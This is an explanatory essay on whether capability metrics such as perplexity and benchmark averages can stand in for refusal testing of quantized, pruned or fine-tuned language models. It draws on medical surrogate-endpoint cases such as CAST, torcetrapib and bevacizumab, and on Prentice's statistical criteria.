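# When capability metrics can and cannot stand in for safety tests of language models

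## What it means for one measurement to stand in for another

A large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants, writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which its developers set by training. They train chat models to carry out useful requests and refuse harmful ones. Many people then run an altered copy of the finished model, such as a smaller one that fits on a laptop or one with extra training for a particular job. Whoever makes the copy has to check that it still works, and the cheapest checks measure general ability. These checks can stand in for a test of refusal only if their results also indicate how the copy responds to harmful requests. Medical statisticians have studied substitute measurements since the 1980s and call them surrogate endpoints.

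In a typical case, Kurt (2026) stored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with eight billion weights, in 13 formats that use fewer bits per weight (*Which Quantization Should I Use?*). One popular format uses about 4.5 bits per weight instead of 16. It shrank the file by 69 percent, from about 15 gibibytes to 4.6, and nearly doubled the speed of text generation on Kurt's server. The compressed copy's average score on five benchmarks fell from 69.47 to 69.15, and its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts ordinary text (lower is better), rose from 7.32 to 7.56. Kurt did not test refusal, so a developer who wants to release this copy must decide whether to run such a test or take the steady scores as a sign that refusal has not changed much either.

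### The measurements

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. For a text of n tokens, where p₁ is the probability that the model assigned to the first token, p₂ the probability it assigned to the second after reading the first, and so on:

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n )

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens of a text, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their mean is 1.39, and the exponential of that mean, the perplexity, is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens, and a lower value is better. If the first two probabilities were swapped, the perplexity would still be 4, although the model's predictions would have changed for two of the three tokens.

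A small change in perplexity can hide changes in a model's individual predictions. *Perplexity*, a documentation page for llama.cpp, a widely used program that runs models on ordinary computers, reports that storing Llama 3 8B in 4-bit form raised its perplexity from 6.23 to 6.41, or about 3 percent. Yet the original and 4-bit versions had the same most likely next token only 91.9 percent of the time. The page also warns against comparing perplexity between different models, and notes that fine-tuned models usually score worse on it even when people rate their output higher.

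A benchmark average is the mean of a model's scores on several standard tests. Kurt's average gives equal weight to five tests, covering school mathematics, common sense, instruction following, general knowledge and truthfulness. The 4-bit copy's average fell by only 0.32 points, reflecting a loss of 1.07 in general knowledge, a gain of 0.13 in instruction following and small losses elsewhere. Perplexity, benchmark averages and automatic scores of text quality are all capability metrics.

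The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. To measure it, a tester sends the model a fixed list of requests and labels each reply as a refusal or as compliance, often with the help of a second language model, called a judge model. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) tests compressed models on a list of 939 instructions that a model ought to decline. A model that declines 845 of them has a refusal rate of 90 percent.

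Developers want a model to be harmless, meaning that its replies neither cause harm nor help anyone cause it. Refusal is only part of this. A model can open with a disclaimer and then supply the dangerous material anyway, and it can give biased or false answers to requests that nobody would expect it to refuse. A higher refusal rate is also not always better, since a model that refused everything would score 100 percent and be useless. Over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests, therefore has to be measured separately, using harmless prompts.

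### The modifications

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits each, usually 8 or 4 instead of 16. In one simple 4-bit format that Kurt describes, the software divides the weights into blocks of 32, stores one scale for each block, and replaces every weight with a whole number from −8 to 7. With a scale of 0.05, a weight of 0.16 becomes the number 3, which the program reads back as 0.15. Rounding changes nearly every weight slightly, and the developer does not choose which of the model's behaviours this will affect.

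Pruning removes weights, or whole groups of them, that seem to contribute little. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new examples, for instance to make it better at medical questions. Merging combines the weights of two or more related models, often by averaging them, to get one model with the abilities of each.

### The quality gate

A quality gate is a release rule that approves a modified model if its capability metrics have held. The measuring part of this practice is easy to document. llama.cpp describes the accuracy loss from quantization as "usually measured" in perplexity or in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the quantized model's predicted probabilities move away from the original's. The documentation for Qwen, Alibaba's model family, shows users how to quantize a model and then check its perplexity, though it notes that the usual test text is poorly suited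 to chat models.

A perplexity check works well for finding broken files but is less reliable for detecting selective damage. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) examined compressed models in a public library and reports that the five non-functional copies it measured had between 27 and 5,700 times the perplexity of their originals, while the 4-bit copies stayed within about 5 percent. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) recommends a perplexity check to screen out unusable copies, but it also describes a pair of 2-bit copies whose perplexity had risen by 45 and 48 percent. The ability to define rare words had fallen by 3.6 percent in one copy and 43.6 percent in the other. Perplexity therefore failed to track word knowledge, a capability much closer to what perplexity measures than refusal is.

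The other half of the practice is doing less safety testing when quality scores are good. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, writes that many developers check quality first and may reduce or postpone safety tests if it looks preserved. The paper doesn't count these developers, and the software manuals show only that people measure perplexity, so it is unclear how common the full shortcut is. The shortcut could miss what Kadadekar, who audited 51 combinations of model and storage format, calls "hidden-danger" copies, whose quality scores stay within 2 percentage points of the original's, or improve, while their refusal rates fall by at least 10. A copy that has lost both quality and refusal is less of a worry because the quality check will stop it.

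### Surrogates and the outcomes they replace

In medicine, the true endpoint is the outcome that matters to the patient, such as survival or avoiding a stroke. Investigators can instead judge a treatment by a surrogate endpoint. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the US drug regulator and the National Institutes of Health, defines this as a stand-in for measuring patients' well-being, functioning or survival directly. Blood pressure is the standard example. Many trials with many drugs have shown that lowering it reduces strokes, so a new drug's effect on blood pressure can stand in for its effect on strokes, and the trial can be smaller and faster. According to the FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, the agency approved 45 percent of new drugs between 2010 and 2012 based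 on a surrogate endpoint.

The glossary grades surrogates by the evidence behind them. A candidate surrogate is still under evaluation. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong scientific rationale but too little clinical data. A validated surrogate has a clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence that an effect on the surrogate predicts a specific benefit. Much of the disagreement about capability metrics is over which of these grades, if any, applies to them as surrogates for refusal.

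The roles in a clinical trial carry over to a modified model as follows.

| Role | Trial of a blood-pressure drug | Modification of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | The drug | The modification, such as 4-bit storage |
| Control | Placebo or an older drug | The original model |
| Surrogate endpoint | Blood pressure | A capability metric |
| True endpoint | Stroke | Refusal of harmful requests |
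| Unit | A patient | A prompt |
| Trial | One randomised comparison | One modified model compared with its original |

Statisticians write S for the surrogate, T for the true endpoint and Z for the treatment, which is 0 for the control and 1 for the new treatment. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, add subscripts for patient i in trial j. For a language model, T is 1 if the model refuses prompt i and 0 if it complies. The effect of the modification on T is then the modified copy's refusal rate minus the original's. If the original refuses 90 percent of harmful requests and the copy refuses 78 percent, the effect is −12 percentage points. In Kurt's case, the effect on S is −0.32 benchmark points, and the effect on T is unknown.

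The developer needs a link between those two effects. In *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, DeMets, Psaty and Fleming call a surrogate valid when a treatment's effect on it reliably predicts the effect on the outcome that matters to patients, and they stress that a correlation between the two measurements is not enough. Even if capable models generally refused harmful requests more reliably than weak ones, the developer could not infer from that correlation whether a particular change that does not lower the benchmark score also leaves refusal intact.

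Language model testing differs from medical trials in two ways. A tester can give both models the same prompt, whereas a patient normally receives either the drug or the control, so the comparison is cleaner than most medical ones. But while doctors can record blood pressure and stroke in the same person, developers usually compute perplexity on encyclopedia text and refusal on a list of harmful requests, so no single prompt yields both numbers. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) addresses the same problem in commercial AI products, where offline tests score a system's outputs and the outcome of interest is what users later do. Schultzberg treats each change to the product as one trial and compares effects across many changes, so the two measurements need not come from the same prompt or user.

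### Inferring safety from an absence of change

Medicine and language model development differ most in what people infer from a surrogate. Medical investigators usually see the surrogate change and infer a benefit. If a drug lowers blood pressure, for example, they infer that it will prevent strokes. A developer at a quality gate sees no change in the surrogate and infers that no harm has occurred. Developers who quantize a model hope to leave the true endpoint, such as its refusals, unchanged rather than improve it.

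Medical statistics has different rules for showing that a treatment is better and for showing that it is not unacceptably worse. In a superiority trial, investigators claim success if the whole 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between treatment and control (the range of differences compatible with the data) lies above zero. In a non-inferiority trial, they choose in advance the largest acceptable loss, called the margin, and the whole interval must lie above minus that margin. An observed difference of zero is therefore not enough. For example, if a model and its copy each refuse 90 of 100 harmful prompts, and the two runs are treated as independent samples, the interval runs from about −8 to +8 points, which does not rule out a loss of 5. With 939 prompts and the same 90 percent rates, the interval narrows to less than 3 points either way, which meets a margin of 5. Reports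 that describe scores as "almost unchanged" seldom state a margin, and Kadadekar states that the 2-point band in the hidden-danger definition is a practical tolerance, not a formal test of equivalence.

A larger sample does not help if the measurement is insensitive. Regulators call a trial's ability to detect a real difference its assay sensitivity. A trial without it makes two treatments look more alike than they are. According to the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), poor sensitivity therefore raises the chance of a false finding of non-inferiority, but not of a false finding of superiority. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) adds that two drugs with similar results may both have worked or may both have failed.

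For language models, the less a metric responds to changes in refusal, the more easily a damaged copy passes the check. A mathematics benchmark contains no harmful requests, so a model could stop refusing them and still get the same score. The European guideline considers a trial with a third group on placebo ideal because investigators can then confirm that the trial can distinguish a working drug from no drug. Developers could do the equivalent by including a copy known to have lost its refusals. If the capability metrics do not distinguish that copy from the original, stable scores in other cases are not evidence about refusal.

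It is still risky to infer an outcome from a change in a surrogate. Surrogates for benefit can mislead in other ways, as when drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack turned out to triple the death rate. Doctors also monitor some measurements for signs of harm, which the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group calls safety biomarkers. One is the corrected QT interval, an electrocardiogram measurement that helps show whether a drug might provoke a dangerous heart rhythm. When a safety biomarker shows no sign of harm, that does give some reassurance. But each of these markers has a known connection to one specific kind of injury, whereas developers chose perplexity and the common benchmarks for their connection to general ability.

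There are three positions on what the developer of the 4-bit copy should do. The first is that a separate refusal test is unnecessary if perplexity and benchmark scores have held steady, because refusal will have held steady too. The second, which Kadadekar defends for quantized models, is that developers must test safety directly after every modification, whatever the capability scores are. The third, adapted from Schultzberg's proposal for AI products, is that a metric can replace the direct test for a class of modifications once past cases in that class have shown that effects on the metric predict effects on refusal.

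## Surrogates that failed in medicine, and some that held

Medical researchers have also had to choose whether to trust a surrogate, measure the outcome itself, or trust the surrogate only for treatments like those already tested. They know the results of many of these decisions because deaths were later recorded in large trials. In two of the best-documented failures, drugs for irregular heartbeats and for cholesterol improved the surrogate but increased deaths. In another, a breast cancer drug delayed tumour growth without lengthening life.

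### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many heart attack survivors have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Research in the 1980s showed that survivors with many of these beats had an unusually high risk of sudden death. Several drugs could suppress the beats, and the cardiologist Mike Lauer recalls in NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018) that doctors reasoned the drugs should therefore lower the risk. Doctors came to prescribe the drugs to hundreds of thousands of patients a year. Many doctors thought a placebo-controlled trial would be unethical because the benefit seemed obvious.

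The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) went ahead anyway, with the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine. The investigators first gave each recruit a drug and recorded the heartbeat, then randomised only the patients whose extra beats a drug had suppressed. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 1,727 of 2,309 recruits, or 75 percent, passed this stage. The surrogate had therefore already improved in everyone who went on to take encainide or flecainide, so the trial was an unusually direct test of whether suppression saves lives.

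After an average of 10 months in CAST, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 percent), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0 percent). Non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs should have prevented, totaled 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The death rate from all causes was 2.5 times as high on the drugs as on placebo (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the rate of arrhythmic events was 3.6 times as high. Accounts of the trial often mention a tripled death rate, which is higher than its estimate for deaths from all causes.

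The investigators stopped both drugs. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Moricizine continued in a second trial, which the investigators also ended early. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, an account of both trials, reports that too many patients on moricizine died of heart problems in their first two weeks, and that a long-term survival benefit by then looked unlikely.

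### Torcetrapib and HDL cholesterol

The evidence for cholesterol as a surrogate was much better. Statins lower LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in artery walls, by about 30 percent, and across statin trials the drop in LDL predicted the effect on survival. HDL cholesterol seemed to be the next target. Even after statins had lowered their LDL, patients with low HDL had more heart attacks, and NEJM Journal Watch wrote at the time that raising HDL should, in theory, prevent some of them. The drug torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles.

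The ILLUMINATE trial tested torcetrapib in 15,067 people with cardiovascular disease or diabetes, all of whom took the statin atorvastatin. The investigators gave 7,533 of them torcetrapib and 7,534 a placebo, and planned to follow them for four and a half years. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) gives the results at 12 months. HDL cholesterol had risen by 34.2 mg/dL on torcetrapib and 0.5 on placebo, from a starting average of about 49. LDL cholesterol had fallen by 21.5 mg/dL on torcetrapib and risen by 0.9 on placebo. Taken alone, both changes favored approving the drug.

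The trial's safety board stopped it after patients had been followed for a median of 550 days. By then, 6.2 percent of the torcetrapib group had had a major cardiovascular event, compared with 5.0 percent of the placebo group, and 1.2 percent had died, compared with 0.8 percent. Patients on torcetrapib died at a rate 58 percent higher than those on placebo (a hazard ratio of 1.58).

Nobody has fully explained the deaths. Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg, compared with 0.9 on placebo, and it raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Rader, commenting on the trial in 2007, thought both changes had probably contributed. But blood pressure alone is a poor explanation, because patients whose pressure rose by 2.5 mm Hg or less died more often (1.5 percent) than those whose pressure rose more (0.9 percent). Deaths were also more common among patients whose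 potassium had dropped or whose bicarbonate had risen, which fits an excess of aldosterone better. And 40 patients on torcetrapib died of non-cardiovascular causes, compared with 20 on placebo, deaths that cholesterol was always unlikely to predict.

An earlier imaging study, ILLUSTRATE, had already given reason for concern. Torcetrapib changed HDL and LDL as expected but did not slow the build-up of plaque in arteries, which is a measure closer to the disease than cholesterol levels in the blood.

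### Bevacizumab and progression-free survival

Progression-free survival is the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies. Cancer trials use it because investigators can measure it sooner than overall survival. Bevacizumab (Avastin), which blocks a protein that tumours use to grow new blood vessels, had shrunk tumours in 9 percent of patients with heavily treated breast cancer. According to CancerNetwork's *Avastin Benefits Metastatic Breast Cancer*, investigators hoped for better results in patients at an earlier stage because breast cancers produce more kinds of vessel-promoting substances as they advance, so blocking only one should work better early on.

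The E2100 trial assigned 722 patients to the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel, alone or with bevacizumab. *Antiangiogenic therapy in breast cancer* gives the published median progression-free survival as 11.8 months with bevacizumab and 5.9 without. *Targeting Angiogenesis in Breast Cancer* reports similar overall survival in the two groups, with medians of 25.2 and 26.7 months.

The FDA's own analysis put the gain in progression-free survival at 5.5 months. Its outside advisers voted 5 to 4 against approval in 2007, partly because they doubted that the delay benefited patients much without longer survival or milder symptoms. The agency still approved the drug in February 2008, on condition that two trials already under way confirm the effect. *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication* (Pazdur, 2010) reviews the results. Bevacizumab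 delayed progression by 0.9 months in AVADO (1.9 in the published report) and by 1.2 or 2.9 months in RIBBON1, depending on the chemotherapy. None of the four breast cancer trials showed a significant gain in overall survival, and between 0.8 and 1.2 percent of patients died of causes that the FDA attributed to the drug. The advisers voted 12 to 1 for withdrawal in July 2010, and the FDA later withdrew the approval for breast cancer.

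The first estimate of the surrogate effect was too high, which was part of the problem. Investigators had stopped E2100 after 357 of the 546 planned events, and Pazdur notes that an early result can be a "random high". A later trial of the same combination, MERiDiAN, found medians of 11.0 months with bevacizumab and 8.8 without. This smaller delay was real, but it did not lengthen survival. Some patients in the comparison groups later received bevacizumab, which could have hidden a survival gain. *Bevacizumab and Breast Cancer* reports that this happened for 40 percent of patients in AVADO. Switching cannot explain the lack of a survival gain in E2100, which did not allow it.

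Whether this counts as a failure depends partly on what patients value. Several of the FDA's advisers had considered a delay of 5.5 months a benefit in itself, and the European Medicines Agency kept its approval on the same data. Still, progression-free survival failed as a stand-in for overall survival in breast cancer. It predicts overall survival well in advanced colorectal cancer, according to the Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025).

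### Four reasons for failure

The biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets distinguished four ways a surrogate can mislead. The National Academies' *Presentation by Thomas Fleming* summarises a talk in which Fleming explained them with examples, and DeMets lists them on a teaching slide in *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*. All four concern causes, and a surrogate works best when the disease harms the patient through the surrogate and the treatment acts on the patient only by changing the surrogate.

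**The surrogate is off the causal pathway.** The disease causes both the surrogate and the outcome, but the surrogate does not cause the outcome. Pregnant women with HIV are more likely to pass the virus to their babies if they have low counts of immune cells called CD4 cells. The drug interleukin-2 raises the count but does not reduce transmission, because a low count is a sign of advanced infection, not the cause of transmission.

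**The treatment affects only one of several pathways.** The surrogate lies on one pathway from disease to outcome, but the disease also acts through others that the treatment doesn't affect. The effect on the surrogate is then larger than the benefit to the patient. Bevacizumab fits best here, though neither Fleming nor DeMets classifies it. About 80 percent of the progression events in its first-line trials came from measurable tumours, mainly on scans. The drug slowed the growth of those tumours, but the cancer presumably went on shortening patients' lives in ways that the scans missed. Because some patients died from side effects, part of the failure may belong under the last heading instead.

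**The surrogate is not on the pathway of the treatment's effect, or is insensitive to it.** Children with chronic granulomatous disease get serious infections because their immune cells kill bacteria poorly. Researchers planned to judge gamma-interferon by whether it improved bacterial killing in a laboratory test, which would have spared half the children a year of placebo injections. But they worried that the test might mislead, so they ran a 12-month trial that measured infections instead. Gamma-interferon cut serious infections by 70 percent but had no effect on bacterial killing, so relying on the laboratory test would have led them to discard a good treatment.

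**The treatment acts by mechanisms independent of the disease.** The treatment changes the outcome directly, in ways the surrogate does not capture. Fleming places CAST and torcetrapib here. The death rate in CAST more than doubled, so the drugs must have done some harm of their own. Extra heartbeats might simply be a sign of a damaged heart, which would put CAST under the first heading. That would explain why suppressing them did no good, but not the increase in deaths.

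In Fleming's example of a drug for anaemia, a surrogate failed despite a strong correlation. Patients with kidney failure often have a low haematocrit, the share of their blood made up of red cells. A trial compared a high and a standard dose of epoetin, a drug that raises haematocrit. Within each group, patients with a haematocrit 10 points higher had a 30 percent lower risk of death. The high dose raised haematocrit by nearly 10 points more than the standard dose, which suggested it would reduce deaths by at least 25 percent. Instead, the death rate was 30 percent higher, probably because the high dose caused blood clots. Patients with naturally higher values did better, but raising haematocrit with more of the drug did not give others the same benefit. A correlation between benchmark scores and refusal across released models could mislead in the same way, for instance if it arose because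 some developers put more work into both.

The interferon trial is the closest medical parallel to a quality gate, because the laboratory test result stayed the same while the outcome changed a great deal. The change that the test missed was an improvement, but a developer who relies on steady benchmark scores could miss a loss of safety. A modification could also cause direct harm, as in CAST, if it damages refusal through a mechanism other than a change in general ability.

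### Viral load and blood pressure

Some surrogates have served patients well for decades. One is HIV viral load, the amount of the virus's genetic material in the blood. The virus causes the disease, and antiviral drugs work by stopping it from multiplying, so viral load tracks the main process by which infection leads to illness. The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* lists an undetectable viral load as grounds for full approval of antivirals. For patients who have already had many treatments, it lists a smaller effect, a drop of more than 0.5 on a logarithmic scale, to less than about a third of the starting level.

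Fleming was more cautious about which patients this covers. He thought a year of undetectable virus was probably a reliable guide to whether treatment prevents AIDS-defining illness and death in people with advanced infection, whose CD4 count is below 150. He called the long-term prediction much more complicated for people who were recently infected, although the surrogate would be most useful for them because they may stay well for years.

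The CD4 count, another HIV measurement with an obvious link to the disease, has a weaker record as a surrogate. DeMets describes a trial that compared the drugs didanosine and zalcitabine in 467 patients who could not tolerate the standard treatment. After two months, the CD4 count favoured didanosine by about 20 cells, yet 100 patients on didanosine died, compared with 88 on zalcitabine. The difference in deaths could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but it does not support choosing the drug with the better CD4 count.

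Blood pressure is the most broadly accepted surrogate. The FDA's table names the type of drug for most surrogates, but it lists blood pressure in hypertension as "mechanism agnostic", meaning that a drug may lower it in any way. Trials of many different drugs support this for stroke. DeMets and colleagues describe blood pressure more narrowly, as validated for trials of antihypertensive drugs, and warn that a surrogate may not carry over to a new class of drugs or even to another drug in the same class. When asked at a talk whether blood pressure could also support health claims for foods, Fleming said that ideally he would validate it for each class of agents, though he might accept it for a food that lowered pressure by the same mechanism as a tested drug.

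The disagreement is about how much weight to give a surrogate's past success. Another listener asked whether a surrogate becomes trustworthy once many treatments with different mechanisms agree on it. Fleming said that such agreement is real evidence, but that cholesterol had seemed to have it until torcetrapib. He calls extending a surrogate from tested treatments to an untested one "bridging". Dose also matters. Aggressive lowering of blood sugar in diabetes increased deaths in one large trial, and Fleming lists very large reductions in blood pressure among the cases where a larger change is not always better.

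Another surrogate that has held is the return of colon cancer after surgery. In a pooled analysis of 18 randomised trials, treatments that delayed or prevented recurrence lengthened survival in proportion. But recurrence comes shortly before death in many of these patients, so using it saves little time. Fleming commented that "surrogates tend to work best where you need them the least". For a language model, the nearest equivalent would be a short refusal test in place of a long one. The short test would probably be a better guide than perplexity, but it would already be a safety test.

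### How regulators responded

The FDA does not accept a surrogate for a disease in general. Each entry in its table names the patients, the measurement, the drug's mechanism and the kind of approval that the measurement can support, and the agency decides case by case whether an entry applies to a new drug. These are some of them:

| Surrogate | Patients | Drugs | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetectable HIV in blood plasma | People with HIV-1 | Antivirals | Traditional |
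| Blood pressure | People with hypertension | Any mechanism | Traditional |
| LDL cholesterol | People with inherited or other high cholesterol | Lipid-lowering drugs | Traditional |
| Amyloid plaque in the brain | People with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia from Alzheimer's disease | Monoclonal antibodies | Accelerated |
| Dystrophin in muscle | People with Duchenne muscular dystrophy and certain mutations | Antisense drugs | Accelerated |

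The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992, when patients with HIV urgently needed new drugs. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on the drug's effect on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, while further trials test for that benefit. If those trials don't confirm it, the FDA may withdraw the approval, as it did with bevacizumab, and says it then stops accepting the surrogate for that use.

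The system depends on companies finishing the trials. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* describes eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy that the FDA approved in 2016 after a small trial showed a slight rise in the muscle protein dystrophin. The FDA then approved three similar drugs on the same surrogate, and no company had completed a study confirming that any of them helped patients. In 2021 the agency approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it cleared amyloid plaque, although FDA statisticians had found no link in the main trials between clearing plaque and how patients fared. Three FDA advisers resigned, and the manufacturer later took the drug off the market.

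Reviews have found weak or missing evidence for many accepted surrogates. A 2024 review cited by the Institute for Progress looked at 37 surrogates used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, nobody had published a meta-analysis comparing effects on the surrogate with effects on patients. Of the other 15, only 3 showed consistently strong associations. In cancer, according to the Federation of American Scientists, only 1 of 15 validation studies by the FDA found a strong correlation with overall survival. Many drugs therefore reached patients without anyone having checked the link, though a surrogate may be valid even if nobody has checked it. The FDA's table of surrogates has no column for the evidence, the researcher Joshua Wallach told MDedge.

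Britain has a similar gap. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* examined 18 appraisals of cancer drugs by NICE, the body that advises England's health service on which treatments to fund. The appraisals relied on 37 surrogates. Companies supported 11 of them with randomised trials, 7 with observational studies and 12 with clinical opinion, and offered no evidence for the remaining 7.

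Bone density shows what it takes to validate a surrogate thoroughly. In a trial that DeMets describes, sodium fluoride increased bone density in the spine by 35 percent among women with osteoporosis, but the women taking it had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 in the control group, so denser bone was evidently not always stronger. Researchers who wanted to use bone density to test newer drugs therefore had to show that it predicted fractures across many trials. The University of Sheffield's *Breakthrough set to accelerate osteoporosis drug development* reports that they assembled 52 randomised trials. The FDA (2025) accepted the result in December of that year, 12 years after the project began. Bone density was the first surrogate to complete the agency's formal qualification programme, and the decision covers only total hip density, measured by X-ray scan, in postmenopausal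 women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture.

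## Criteria that can be checked within a single trial

Validating bone density as a surrogate took 52 randomised trials, but a statistician can check the earliest formal criteria for surrogates in one trial, provided it recorded both the surrogate and the true endpoint for every patient. The equivalent for a language model is a single modified copy, which a tester compares with the original model on each prompt.

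A hypothetical example shows what each criterion requires. A tester sends the same 1,000 harmful prompts to a chat model and four modified copies of it. One judge model labels each reply as well written (S = 1) or not (S = 0), and another labels it as a refusal (T = 1) or not (T = 0). Z is 0 for the original model and 1 for any copy.

| Version (invented figures) | Well-written replies | Refusals among them | Refusals among the other replies | All refusals |
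|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 800 | 720 (90%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 800 (80%) |
| Copy A | 600 | 540 (90%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 700 (70%) |
| Copy B | 600 | 450 (75%) | 100 of 400 (25%) | 550 (55%) |
| Copy C | 800 | 600 (75%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 650 (65%) |
| Copy D | 900 | 675 (75%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 700 (70%) |

A quality gate based only on the number of well-written replies would block copies A and B and pass C and D. But C's refusal rate has fallen by 15 percentage points and D's by 10, so both are hidden-danger cases.

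### Prentice's definition and conditions

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, defined a surrogate by the test it permits. When investigators test whether a treatment affects the surrogate, the result must also be a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true endpoint. In symbols, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(S ∣ Z) = P(S) exactly when P(T ∣ Z) = P(T)

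The left-hand equation means that S has the same distribution with and without the treatment, and the right-hand one means the same for T. The definition covers only whether an effect exists, because Prentice thought a rule about the size of effects would be much harder to apply.

Prentice then turned the definition into conditions that investigators can check against data. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, set them out as four:

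| Condition | In symbols | For a modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the true endpoint | P(T ∣ Z) ≠ P(T) | The copy's refusal rate differs from the original's |
| Effect on the surrogate | P(S ∣ Z) ≠ P(S) | The copy's quality differs from the original's |
| Prognostic value | P(T ∣ S) ≠ P(T) | Refusal is more common at some levels of quality than at others |
| Conditional independence | P(T ∣ S, Z) = P(T ∣ S) | Among replies of equal quality, the copy refuses as often as the original |

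Copy A meets all four criteria. It gives well-written replies less often than the original, and it also refuses less often. Well-written replies are more likely to be refusals. Copy A and the original have the same refusal rates at each level of quality, 90 percent for well-written replies and 40 percent for poorly written ones. Copies B, C and D fail conditional independence because they refuse 15 percentage points less often than the original at each level.

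Conditional independence is the key condition. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, show why with a short derivation for yes-or-no outcomes. A model's refusal rate is an average over the levels of quality, weighted by how common each level is:

P(T = 1 ∣ Z) = Σₛ P(T = 1 ∣ S = s, Z) × P(S = s ∣ Z)

Under conditional independence, the first factor does not depend on Z. If the modification also has no effect on S, the second factor does not depend on Z either, so the original and the copy have the same refusal rate. Investigators need prognostic value to infer an effect on T from an effect on S. Without it, a drug could change the surrogate a great deal and still not help patients.

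The conditions are strict. Prentice considered whether "advanced" breast cancer could replace death from breast cancer as the outcome in trials of mammography. Conditional independence would require a definition of "advanced" broad enough that women without the diagnosis run almost no risk of dying from the disease, but narrow enough that screened and unscreened women with the diagnosis run the same risk. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

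A surrogate in this sense is also specific to particular treatments. Prentice suggested that blood pressure might be a useful surrogate for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but is unlikely to be one for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. He accepted that evidence from one comparison might justify using a surrogate for a family of related treatments, but was "somewhat pessimistic" about the concept as a whole. By the same reasoning, a quality score that captured the effect of 4-bit storage on refusal could still miss the effect of fine-tuning.

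If a test of conditional independence finds no remaining effect of treatment, the trial may have been too small to detect one. Any claim of no difference has this problem. The conditions can therefore expose a poor surrogate but, as MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015) point out in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, can never prove that a surrogate is good.

Buyse and Molenberghs illustrate this with a trial of interferon-alfa in 190 patients with age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease. They asked whether losing two lines on a vision chart by six months could stand in for losing three lines by one year as the trial's outcome. The drug roughly doubled the odds of both losses (odds ratios of 2.01 and 1.93), and patients with the early loss had 19 times the odds of the later one. After adjustment for the early loss, the drug's odds ratio for the later loss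 was 1.44 and no longer significant (p = 0.34). The early loss had passed every test, but the data were also compatible with the drug raising the odds of the later loss by 44 percent through a route other than the early loss.

### The proportion of the effect explained

Freedman and colleagues proposed measuring how much of the treatment's effect the surrogate accounts for. Let β be the treatment's effect on the true endpoint and βₛ the effect that remains after adjustment for the surrogate. Then:

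proportion explained = 1 − βₛ / β

If conditional independence holds, βₛ is zero and the proportion is 1. Statisticians usually measure the effects in log odds, but percentage points are enough for the invented example. Copy B's refusal rate has fallen by 25 points overall and by 15 among replies of equal quality, so quality accounts for 1 − 15/25 = 0.4 of the loss. The proportion is 1 for copy A and 0 for copy C.

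In real trials the estimate is usually very imprecise. Freedman and colleagues applied the formula to a trial in which 3,806 middle-aged men took either cholestyramine, which lowers cholesterol, or a placebo for an average of 7.4 years. About 6.9 percent of the men on the drug had a heart attack or died of coronary disease, compared with 8.8 percent on placebo. The drug's effect in log odds was −0.261 before adjusting for the men's cholesterol at one year and −0.131 after. The estimated share of the benefit explained by cholesterol was therefore 0.50, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.07 to 5.91. In the interferon trial the estimate was 0.45, with an interval from −0.30 to 4.35.

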